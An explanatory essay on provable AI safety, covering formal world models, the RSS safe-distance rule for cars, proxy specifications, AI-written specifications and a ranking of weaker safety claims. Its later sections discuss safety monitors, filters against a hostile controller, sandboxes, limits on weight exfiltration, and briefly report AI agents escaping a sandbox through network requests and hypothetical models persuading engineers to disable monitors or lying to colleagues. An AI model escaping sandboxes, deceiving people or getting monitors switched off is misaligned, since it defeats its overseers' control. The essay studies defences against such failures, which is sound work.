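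Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This answers critics who reject proofs because models can be wrong but then rely on tests, which assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. The reply doesn't make any particular model more accurate, but engineers can monitor an assumption once it is written down. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. However, the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and monitoring checks whether they hold, though an alarm may come too late to help.

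Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann's answer is to tie the certificate to the device cryptographically, which works only if the hardware resists tampering.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, and does not claim that it solves AI risk in general. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can find true and useful bounds for physical systems that include people.

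### Small errors over many steps

In the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the guarantee over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, the guarantee is 99 per cent for 100 steps, 90 per cent for 1,000 and 37 per cent for 10,000. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the guarantee at 99 per cent for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million.

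The result is only a lower limit, because many errors in a model do no harm. The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step stays at or below ε, whatever happened in earlier steps. If engineers know only the average error rate, the limit can be lower. With an average of one error in 10,000 steps, every run of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error, so the limit for a run of that length would be zero.

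Someone also has to establish ε. By the rule for clean runs in the previous section, showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million independent steps without an error. A system running at ten steps a second completes that many steps in 83 hours, but successive steps share the same road and weather, so they are far from independent.

The error rate can also change when the policy does, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue about driving simulators. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator's accident rate for one policy almost exactly matches the real one. They then switch to a new policy that, once in 100 million cases, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. Its accuracy with the old policy would not reveal the problem. This matters particularly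 for learned policies, since training in a flawed simulator also rewards behaviour that works only because of the flaw.

### A safe distance on a real road

Driving is a fair test of the idea that a model can allow for what people might do without predicting what they will do. A useful model has to assume less than the worst case. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that if a car had to treat every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, there would be gridlock all day.

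Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, makes such assumptions explicit. Its basic rule gives the smallest gap that a car may leave behind the car in front:

d = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The following car's speed is v and the leader's is w. The follower takes r seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes by at least b. The leader brakes by at most B. The first three terms come from the wall example. The last subtracts the leader's shortest stopping distance. If the result is negative, the rule sets the gap to zero.

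Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), r is half a second, a is 0.3 g, b is 0.6 g and B is 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The terms come to 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9, so the follower must stay at least 40.5 m behind.

When the gap becomes too small, the car has r seconds to respond and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is an induction like the one for the wall. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, in either a safe gap or a standstill. In traffic, the car can work out a separate acceleration limit for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest, so the calculation stays manageable.

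Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to guarantee that the car never causes an accident, under a formal version of the legal duty of care. The theorem does not rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. If every road user followed the rules and all the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

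In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim presents RSS as a concrete counterexample to the claim that provable safety has no realistic near-term use. A commenter suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim changed the post's title accordingly. Another commenter objected that a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly near pedestrians if the assumptions about pedestrians were wrong.

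The assumptions matter a great deal. In the example, if the gap is exactly 40.5 m and the leader brakes at 1.2 g instead of 1 g, the follower hits it at 7.9 m/s. If the leader brakes as assumed but the follower's tyres allow only 0.5 g, the impact is at 10.8 m/s.

Koopman and colleagues examined these assumptions. One of them, Weast, worked at Intel, which supported the research and was then Mobileye's parent company, so the review was not hostile. They note that few cars brake harder than 1 g, but better tyres or upgraded brakes can raise a car's limit, and the car behind has no way to tell. A lead car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The following car's braking is also uncertain, since it depends on brake temperature, puddles, the slope of the road and how sharply the car is turning. In snow, the lead car may brake on a cleared strip while the following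 car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

They calculated the required gap for different levels of grip, with the other figures as in the example:

| Braking the follower can rely on | Required gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 g | 17 m |
| 0.6 g | 41 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m |

A single rule that was safe in all these conditions would keep cars 695 m apart, or 28 seconds of driving at that speed, even on a dry summer day. Even that distance would not be safe in one case, where the lead car slides down an icy valley, up the far side and then backwards into the car following it.

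Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose the follower can brake at 1 g and the leader at no more than 0.3 g. The formula then allows a gap of zero, because the follower would stop well short of the leader. But the follower may accelerate for half a second while the leader is already braking, so it needs a gap of 1.4 m to avoid a collision. The original proof was correct because it assumed that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum, but a programmer who used the formula without that condition would have had an unsafe car. Koopman and colleagues supplied an extra term for such cases.

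They handle varying conditions by dividing the operational domain into many small ones, such as "dry and flat" or "possible ice", and proving a safe distance for each. The car then has to determine which one it is in. Forecasts and maps can help, for instance by making the car more cautious before a bridge in near-freezing weather. Dividing the domain makes the distances practical, but the proof no longer covers recognising the ice, which is the most uncertain step.

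RSS has since become a reference rule, but it does not prove that a complete car is safe. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as a way to break safety down into conditions that people can check, and treats a safety proof for a whole driving system as a future goal. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists uses of RSS in assigning liability, measuring safety, and writing regulations and standards. RSS also fits the Simplex design for safety filters, with the backup controller carrying out the response RSS requires. In 2026, the strongest evidence of safety for driverless taxis on public roads is still statistical and comes from crash records such as Waymo's.

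The example partly supports both sides of the dispute. RSS is a theorem about a system that includes people, and its bounds are tight enough to let traffic move on a good road. But Dickson is right that no proof can establish how much grip the next hundred metres of road will have.

### Proxies and learned definitions

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to write down what counts as harm. This problem soon came up in the bet about the lock, when onlookers asked whether a purpose-built device that worked in some unheard-of way would count as picking the lock, and whether a robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket would. One of them remarked that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the task.

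When a concept is hard to define, engineers usually substitute a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the specification for an electricity grid limits the load on every line, and one in a million plans that satisfy it would still cause a blackout. An operator who picked a compliant plan at random would almost never pick a bad one, but an AI that compares ten million compliant plans to find the cheapest will have about ten bad ones among them. If those plans are cheap because they leave out spare capacity, which the specification doesn't require, the AI will tend to choose one of them. A proof that the plan meets the specification would be valid but would not prevent the blackout.

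Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This removes the incentive to maximise the proxy. But the AI in the grid example was minimising cost within the limits, not maximising the proxy, and the cheapest plans often exploit whatever the limits omit.

Some concepts don't even have a good proxy. One example is harmful advice, which a specification might forbid a chatbot to give. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so a definition based on outcomes needs an extremely detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's weights, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

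Another option is to learn the definition from examples and use it inside a formal requirement. A rule might state in ordinary logic that the car keeps at least half a metre from every pedestrian, while a neural network identifies the pedestrians. A proof would then cover only what the network labels as a pedestrian. If the network missed someone carrying a mattress, the car could hit that person without violating the specification. Retraining the network would also change what the requirement means without changing its text.

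Engineers can sometimes avoid relying on a learned definition by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a rule that the car must not collide with any solid object doesn't require a definition of "pedestrian". But the sensors must then detect every solid object, so the difficulty moves to the world model. Harms such as deception or unfair treatment have no physical event like a collision that engineers could specify instead.

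Learning a complete set of human preferences is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences, and that even unlimited data would not show which set is right.

### Who checks a specification that an AI wrote?

AI can now write both specifications and proofs. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean turning an informal request into statements that a computer can check. According to Lahiri, this is difficult mainly because only the user knows what they meant.

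Even a short request can be ambiguous. A program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could return 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that was repeated. Lahiri gives a formal condition for the second reading. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. This condition is incomplete because it doesn't limit how many times a number can appear in the result. A program that added a duplicate and returned 1, 1, 3, 4 would still satisfy it.

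Lahiri recommends testing a specification before writing the program, by checking that it accepts outputs known to be correct and rejects altered versions of them. For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the correct answer 2, 3, but also 2 alone or an empty list. The automatic test exposed this flaw, and found five other specifications in the same collection that people had mislabelled or that contained copying errors.

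Getting the tests often means asking the user. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and the programs were short, but the method is promising for specifications in general because people find it much easier to judge an example than a formula.

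Having a second AI check the first is less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. Some accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Formal models written by AI systems have similar faults. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how a particular database keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with that database. Such models from leading AI systems scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code.

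For software, engineers can detect such mismatches by running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. They can also start from a detailed written standard where one exists. A system described by Lahiri turned the official descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications, and then into verified code for reading them. No equivalent document exists for "do no harm", and engineers can't run the real world many times to compare it with a model.

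Ammann would have AI draft parts of the model and look for surprising consequences while people audit the result, because full automation would let the AI's mistakes or hidden aims into the standard by which others judge it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI find cases where two candidate specifications give different results, much as TiCoder does for programs. An engineer could look at a simulated blackout, for example, and decide whether the specification should have forbidden it. But those cases come from the world model, so the engineer won't see any kind of harm that the model leaves out.

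## What is the weakest safety claim that would still be useful?

Nobody has a formula for harm or a complete model of the world in which it happens, so engineers who want a proof have to settle for a smaller claim. That claim can easily be too small to be useful. For example, engineers can prove that a car's control program never divides by zero, but this does little to show that the car won't hit a pedestrian.

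### What makes one claim weaker than another

Most guarantees have the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows", so you can weaken one by promising less or by assuming more. For example, "the car never hits the wall" becomes weaker if it promises only that the car never hits the wall at more than 5 m/s, or if it applies only when the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. In both cases the original claim implies the new one, but not the reverse.

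These are the main candidates for an AI system, starting with the most ambitious:

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| No harm | The system never causes harm |
| Bounded risk | Under a stated model, the probability of harm is at most p |
| Safe set | The machine's state stays in a safe set as long as the machine moves as the model allows |
| Boundary | No forbidden effect crosses a mediated boundary, whatever the policy does |
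| Detection | If a stated assumption fails, the system notices and engages a fallback within a stated time |
| Correct monitor | The monitor's code does what its specification requires |

Claims lower on this list cover less of the world, but only those at the top are in strict logical order. If harm is impossible in a model, its probability there is zero, so "no harm" implies "bounded risk" for any p. It also implies the safe-set claim if leaving the set counts as harm. The claims further down are about different things. For example, a proof that a car stays in its safe set and a proof about what it transmits by radio don't imply each other. The detection claim, unlike the safe-set claim, applies after an assumption has failed. But a system can be safe even with a faulty monitor if it never needs the monitor, so safety doesn't imply detection.

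### Five tests of usefulness

A safety claim is useful if it rules out a harm that somebody cares about. It is more useful if it still holds after retraining, if people can check its assumptions while the system runs, and if a system can't satisfy it by doing nothing. It should also give an operator or regulator something to act on, such as a limit to enforce or an alarm to respond to.

| Claim | Excludes a harm people care about | Survives retraining | Assumptions can be checked in operation | Requires the system to do something | Gives someone something to act on |
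|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Yes, every harm | No | No | No | No |
| Bounded risk | Yes | Only if someone recomputes it | Partly | No | Yes, the limit p |
| Safe set | Yes, physical harms | Yes, if a filter enforces it | Mostly | No | Yes, the operating conditions |
| Boundary | Yes, if the harm needs the forbidden effect | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, the list of permitted effects |
| Detection | Only with enough margin | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, the alarm |
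| Correct monitor | Not by itself | Yes | Partly | Depends on the specification | Very little |

A claim that a system will cause "no harm" is very broad but not very useful, because it gives an inspector no specific condition to check and nobody could list all the assumptions behind it. A claim that bounds the risk of harm is better, though operators can check only part of the model behind it. They can compare the model's predictions of common events with what happens, but checking a predicted rate of one in a million takes millions of trials.

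Nearly every claim on the list fails the test about doing nothing, because an idle system would satisfy it. A parked car stays in its safe set, and an agent that never sends mail never writes to the wrong person. This weakness is less serious than it seems, because idleness is easy to notice. If a taxi doesn't move, its owner finds out within minutes. Ordinary tests can therefore establish that a system does its job, while a proof covers the rare disasters that tests miss. The exceptions are machines such as ventilators, which cause harm by stopping.

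The detection claim depends heavily on its stated time. Suppose the link between the car's sensor and its controller can fail and leave the engine at full power. A timer applies the brakes if no reading arrives for τ seconds. In the worst case the car accelerates for that whole period, so before the failure it needs a gap of at least

v·τ + a·τ²/2 + (v + a·τ)²/(2b).

This is the original threshold for the car and the wall, with the timer's delay in place of the interval between decisions. At 20 m/s, with the same brakes and engine, the car needs 42.8 m if the timer takes 0.1 s, 54.4 m if it takes 0.5 s and 69.4 m if it takes 1 s. An engineer could not calculate these distances from a promise to detect the failure "promptly", because the formula needs a number for the delay.

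A timer can catch a missing reading but not a plausible wrong one, and a car can detect weak brakes only when it uses them. The detection claim therefore has to specify which failures it covers. Some official advice now favours this kind of claim over a one-time certificate. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, published a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

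The claim that the monitor's code is correct is the first on the list that is too weak to be useful by itself. Correct code won't stop a car if nobody has connected the monitor to the brakes. A proof of the warning software would not have saved the F-16 that crashed in Michigan, because its radar altimeter wasn't pointing at the ground. Proving the code correct is worthwhile as a step towards one of the claims higher on the list, but it has little value to the public until someone completes the argument.

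The boundary claim is therefore the weakest one that can be useful on its own. It requires no model of the policy and hardly any model of the world. But it rules out a harm only if that harm can't occur without the forbidden effect, so its usefulness depends on choosing the right effect to forbid.

### A login, a DNA synthesiser and a chip

Advocates of provable safety have proposed several boundaries of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro call the general idea a provable contract, in which secure hardware checks a formal condition before it permits a physical action. Their simplest example is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key.

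The computer version is a machine that nobody can log into without valid credentials. A proof would show that every session began with someone presenting a valid credential, which would rule out a large class of attacks that exploit software flaws. People do care about this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes a researcher in AI control, the field that tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their operators: "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". SSH is the standard program for logging into a remote computer.

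The theorem doesn't require the credentials to be hard to guess. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that prevented unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A verified lock with that code would have satisfied its specification. Even a random eight-digit code has only 100 million possible values, and a program that makes 10,000 guesses a second would try them all in under three hours. If the specification also requires a random code and limits an attacker to ten guesses, the chance of guessing it falls to one in ten million. The remaining harms come from people with valid credentials, including thieves who have stolen them and employees who misuse them.

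For DNA, the modest claim is that a synthesiser can't make any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The proof would cover the comparison of strings of letters and the path from that comparison to the chemistry. But a list of exact sequences is easy to avoid. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter, and none of them need be on the list. Some changes don't even alter the resulting protein, because DNA has at least two spellings for 18 of the 20 standard amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A protein made of 300 amino acids from those 18 therefore has at least 2³⁰⁰ spellings, a 91-digit number. Nobody can list them all, but a machine could translate each order into protein and compare that instead.

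The approved list that Omohundro suggested supports a stronger claim and works better. If the machine makes only approved sequences, and none of them is dangerous, then it makes nothing on the dangerous list. It also refuses any unlisted variant by default. The board could still approve something harmful, and there are other synthesisers with no such check.

The third example is a chip that works only in a permitted place. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. If no fresh confirmation arrives, the chip stops working.

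This proof has an unusually small world model. It doesn't have to predict network delays, because a delay can only make the chip seem further away than it is. Someone who smuggles the chip abroad can't make its replies arrive sooner. The main assumptions are that the key can't be copied out of the chip and that the server is where its owner thinks it is. If a smuggler can extract the key, another device near the server can reply in the chip's place.

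The guarantee covers only the chip's location, though, and most of the harm an AI system can do doesn't depend on where the chip is. A customer on another continent can rent the chip over the internet, and a chip in an approved building can run a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. The claim would help a government enforce an export rule and give it something to act on when a chip stops responding, but it would not make the computation safe.

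### Protecting the machines that run the model

Much of the current work applies boundary claims to the infrastructure around AI models. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts for a RAND report in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they wanted to find out whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. This question is much narrower than whether anyone can prove that a model behaves well.

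ARIA's programme has narrowed in the same way. In its 2026 funding call, under Ammann, it invited proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams could verify today. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the resulting projects, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL are building software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked guarantees. Several customers' queries often share one graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone. The software can isolate customers from one another without interpreting their queries, and this isolation still holds after the developer retrains the model.

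RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a type of data centre that would protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. Its builders would divide the system into separate zones, connect them through data diodes (hardware that lets data pass in only one direction) and formally verify the protocols between zones. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software.

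A proven limit on outgoing data is a weak safety claim, but it can greatly slow the theft of a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and a verified gate lets out at most a gigabyte a day. Stealing them through the gate would take 1,000 days, or 100 days if the thief could compress them to a tenth of their size. The proof only has to show that the number of bytes sent stays within the limit, so it holds however the data is encrypted or disguised. But a gigabyte is only about 250 million tokens of text, so the daily limit would be too low for a popular chatbot, and it wouldn't protect a secret that fits on one page.

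A well-chosen boundary can also make a specification easier to write. In a discussion under *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a commenter agreed that nobody may know how to specify the whole of Linux, but thought it would be easy to specify an inescapable sandbox, in which no program can write to any file outside it. The details of Linux then matter only as far as they affect that property. This is a good reply to people who think engineers must first specify everything the software does. A short specification is easier to get right, but somebody still has to think of every way out. The commenter's version doesn't mention network requests, which the agents at OpenAI used to get out in July 2026.

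### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation regulators have had to decide which claims about learned components they will accept. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has a 2011 supplement, DO-333, that allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Under DO-178C, developers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement. This tracing fails for a trained network because no particular weight implements any particular requirement.

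In its 2024 guidance, the European regulator EASA asked for evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished network. The guidance covers networks that stay frozen after approval. The American regulator, the FAA, made a similar distinction in its roadmap that year between "learned" systems, which no longer change, and "learning" systems, which do. It recommended gaining experience first where failures have minor consequences. Both positions suit proofs about a network's weights, because those proofs no longer apply once the network is retrained.

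Evidence about data is still hard to produce. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies a need for better tools to specify what data a learned component requires and to collect data that meets those requirements. For a vision network, this means describing the images it must handle, which has long been difficult.

Formal verification of the network itself has a modest role. In a joint project with EASA, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace proposed formal methods as a way to meet several of the agency's objectives. Its test case was a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical part has left. A verifier can check such a network for properties including stability, meaning that a small disturbance in the readings doesn't change the estimate much, and monotonicity, meaning that more wear never increases the estimate. A network could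 have both properties and still be wrong about when the part will fail, so its makers would need other evidence of its accuracy. But an airline would be right to reject a network that lacked either property.

For learned functions that could endanger an aircraft directly, the industry standard ASTM F3269 describes the other approach, which is to add a safety filter that engineers can certify by ordinary means. The safety claim is then that the aircraft stays within a set of safe states.

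Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why assurance engineers prefer this arrangement. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. The main weakness they identify is that, on a road, a guard often needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, so its safety still depends partly on a learned component.

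### False confidence

One objection to all these claims is that people will take them to mean more than engineers have proved. A buyer who reads "formally verified" may assume the system is safe and stop asking about the parts outside the proof. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that a system's security "remains swiss cheese even if an individual module is in some sense cheddar", meaning that the system can still have holes when one module has none.

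Verification tools can themselves be flawed. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a frontier AI model found confirmed soundness bugs in four of five popular tools, including Rocq and Verus. ACL2 was the only one without a confirmed bug. The piece recommends paying bounties for such bugs and listing them in the public catalogue of security flaws. That seems sensible if companies and governments will rely on these tools for protection.

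The other objection is that narrow proofs don't prevent the gravest harms. A verified login doesn't restrict what an authorised user asks a model to do, and a byte counter can't detect a message that persuades an engineer to switch the counter off. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepts verification as one important method among several but warns against overstating what it can do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues for spending heavily on these methods as a near-term defence against AI-assisted hacking, but it also disclaims any general solution to AI safety.

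*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that even a narrow proof can block attacks its designers didn't foresee. The engineers who limit outgoing data don't have to guess how a thief would disguise the weights, as long as they correctly specify the result to forbid.

### Narrow proofs inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence among others, such as expert judgement. Under its approach, reviewers check whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are qualified, and whether the verified model matches the system as built. They should also be able to trace the assumptions and check whether the proof covers the properties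 that matter. These checks are a reasonable defence against false confidence, because the case has to state in writing what the proof leaves out.

Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 hours, and a safety filter misses one dangerous proposal in a million. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a billion hours. Testing the controller alone to that standard would take three billion hours without a failure, but showing that it makes at most one dangerous proposal in 1,000 hours takes only about 3,000. The filter's figure needs stronger evidence, which a proof can help provide.

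This calculation depends heavily on the controller and the filter failing independently. If fog misleads both once in 100,000 hours, and an accident follows each time, the accident rate is at least one in 100,000 hours however good the other figures are. The calculation also fails if the controller is hostile. A controller that makes a dangerous proposal at every decision, ten times a second, makes 36,000 an hour, so a filter that misses one in a million lets one through about every 28 hours. A filter that has been proved correct misses none while the proof's assumptions hold, however many dangerous proposals the controller makes. This is the best argument for proving the filter correct even when the rest of the safety case is statistical.

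Layers of defence reduce risk when an attacker has to get through all of them, but they help much less when there are several separate ways in. Suppose thieves could steal a model's weights through the network, by bribing staff, by tampering with hardware before delivery or by carrying out a disk, and each route has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 3.9 per cent. A perfect proof that the network is secure would reduce it only to 3 per cent. The proof may not slow thieves down at all if they can choose the easiest route, so the owners should next spend money on preventing bribery and the theft of disks.

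The proof still helps the people who write the safety case, because they can stop arguing about the network route and examine the proof's assumptions instead. No such proof is available to show that the mail agent won't tell a persuasive lie to a colleague on its list. For that risk, the safety case has to rely on tests, monitoring after deployment and the judgement of whoever approves the system.
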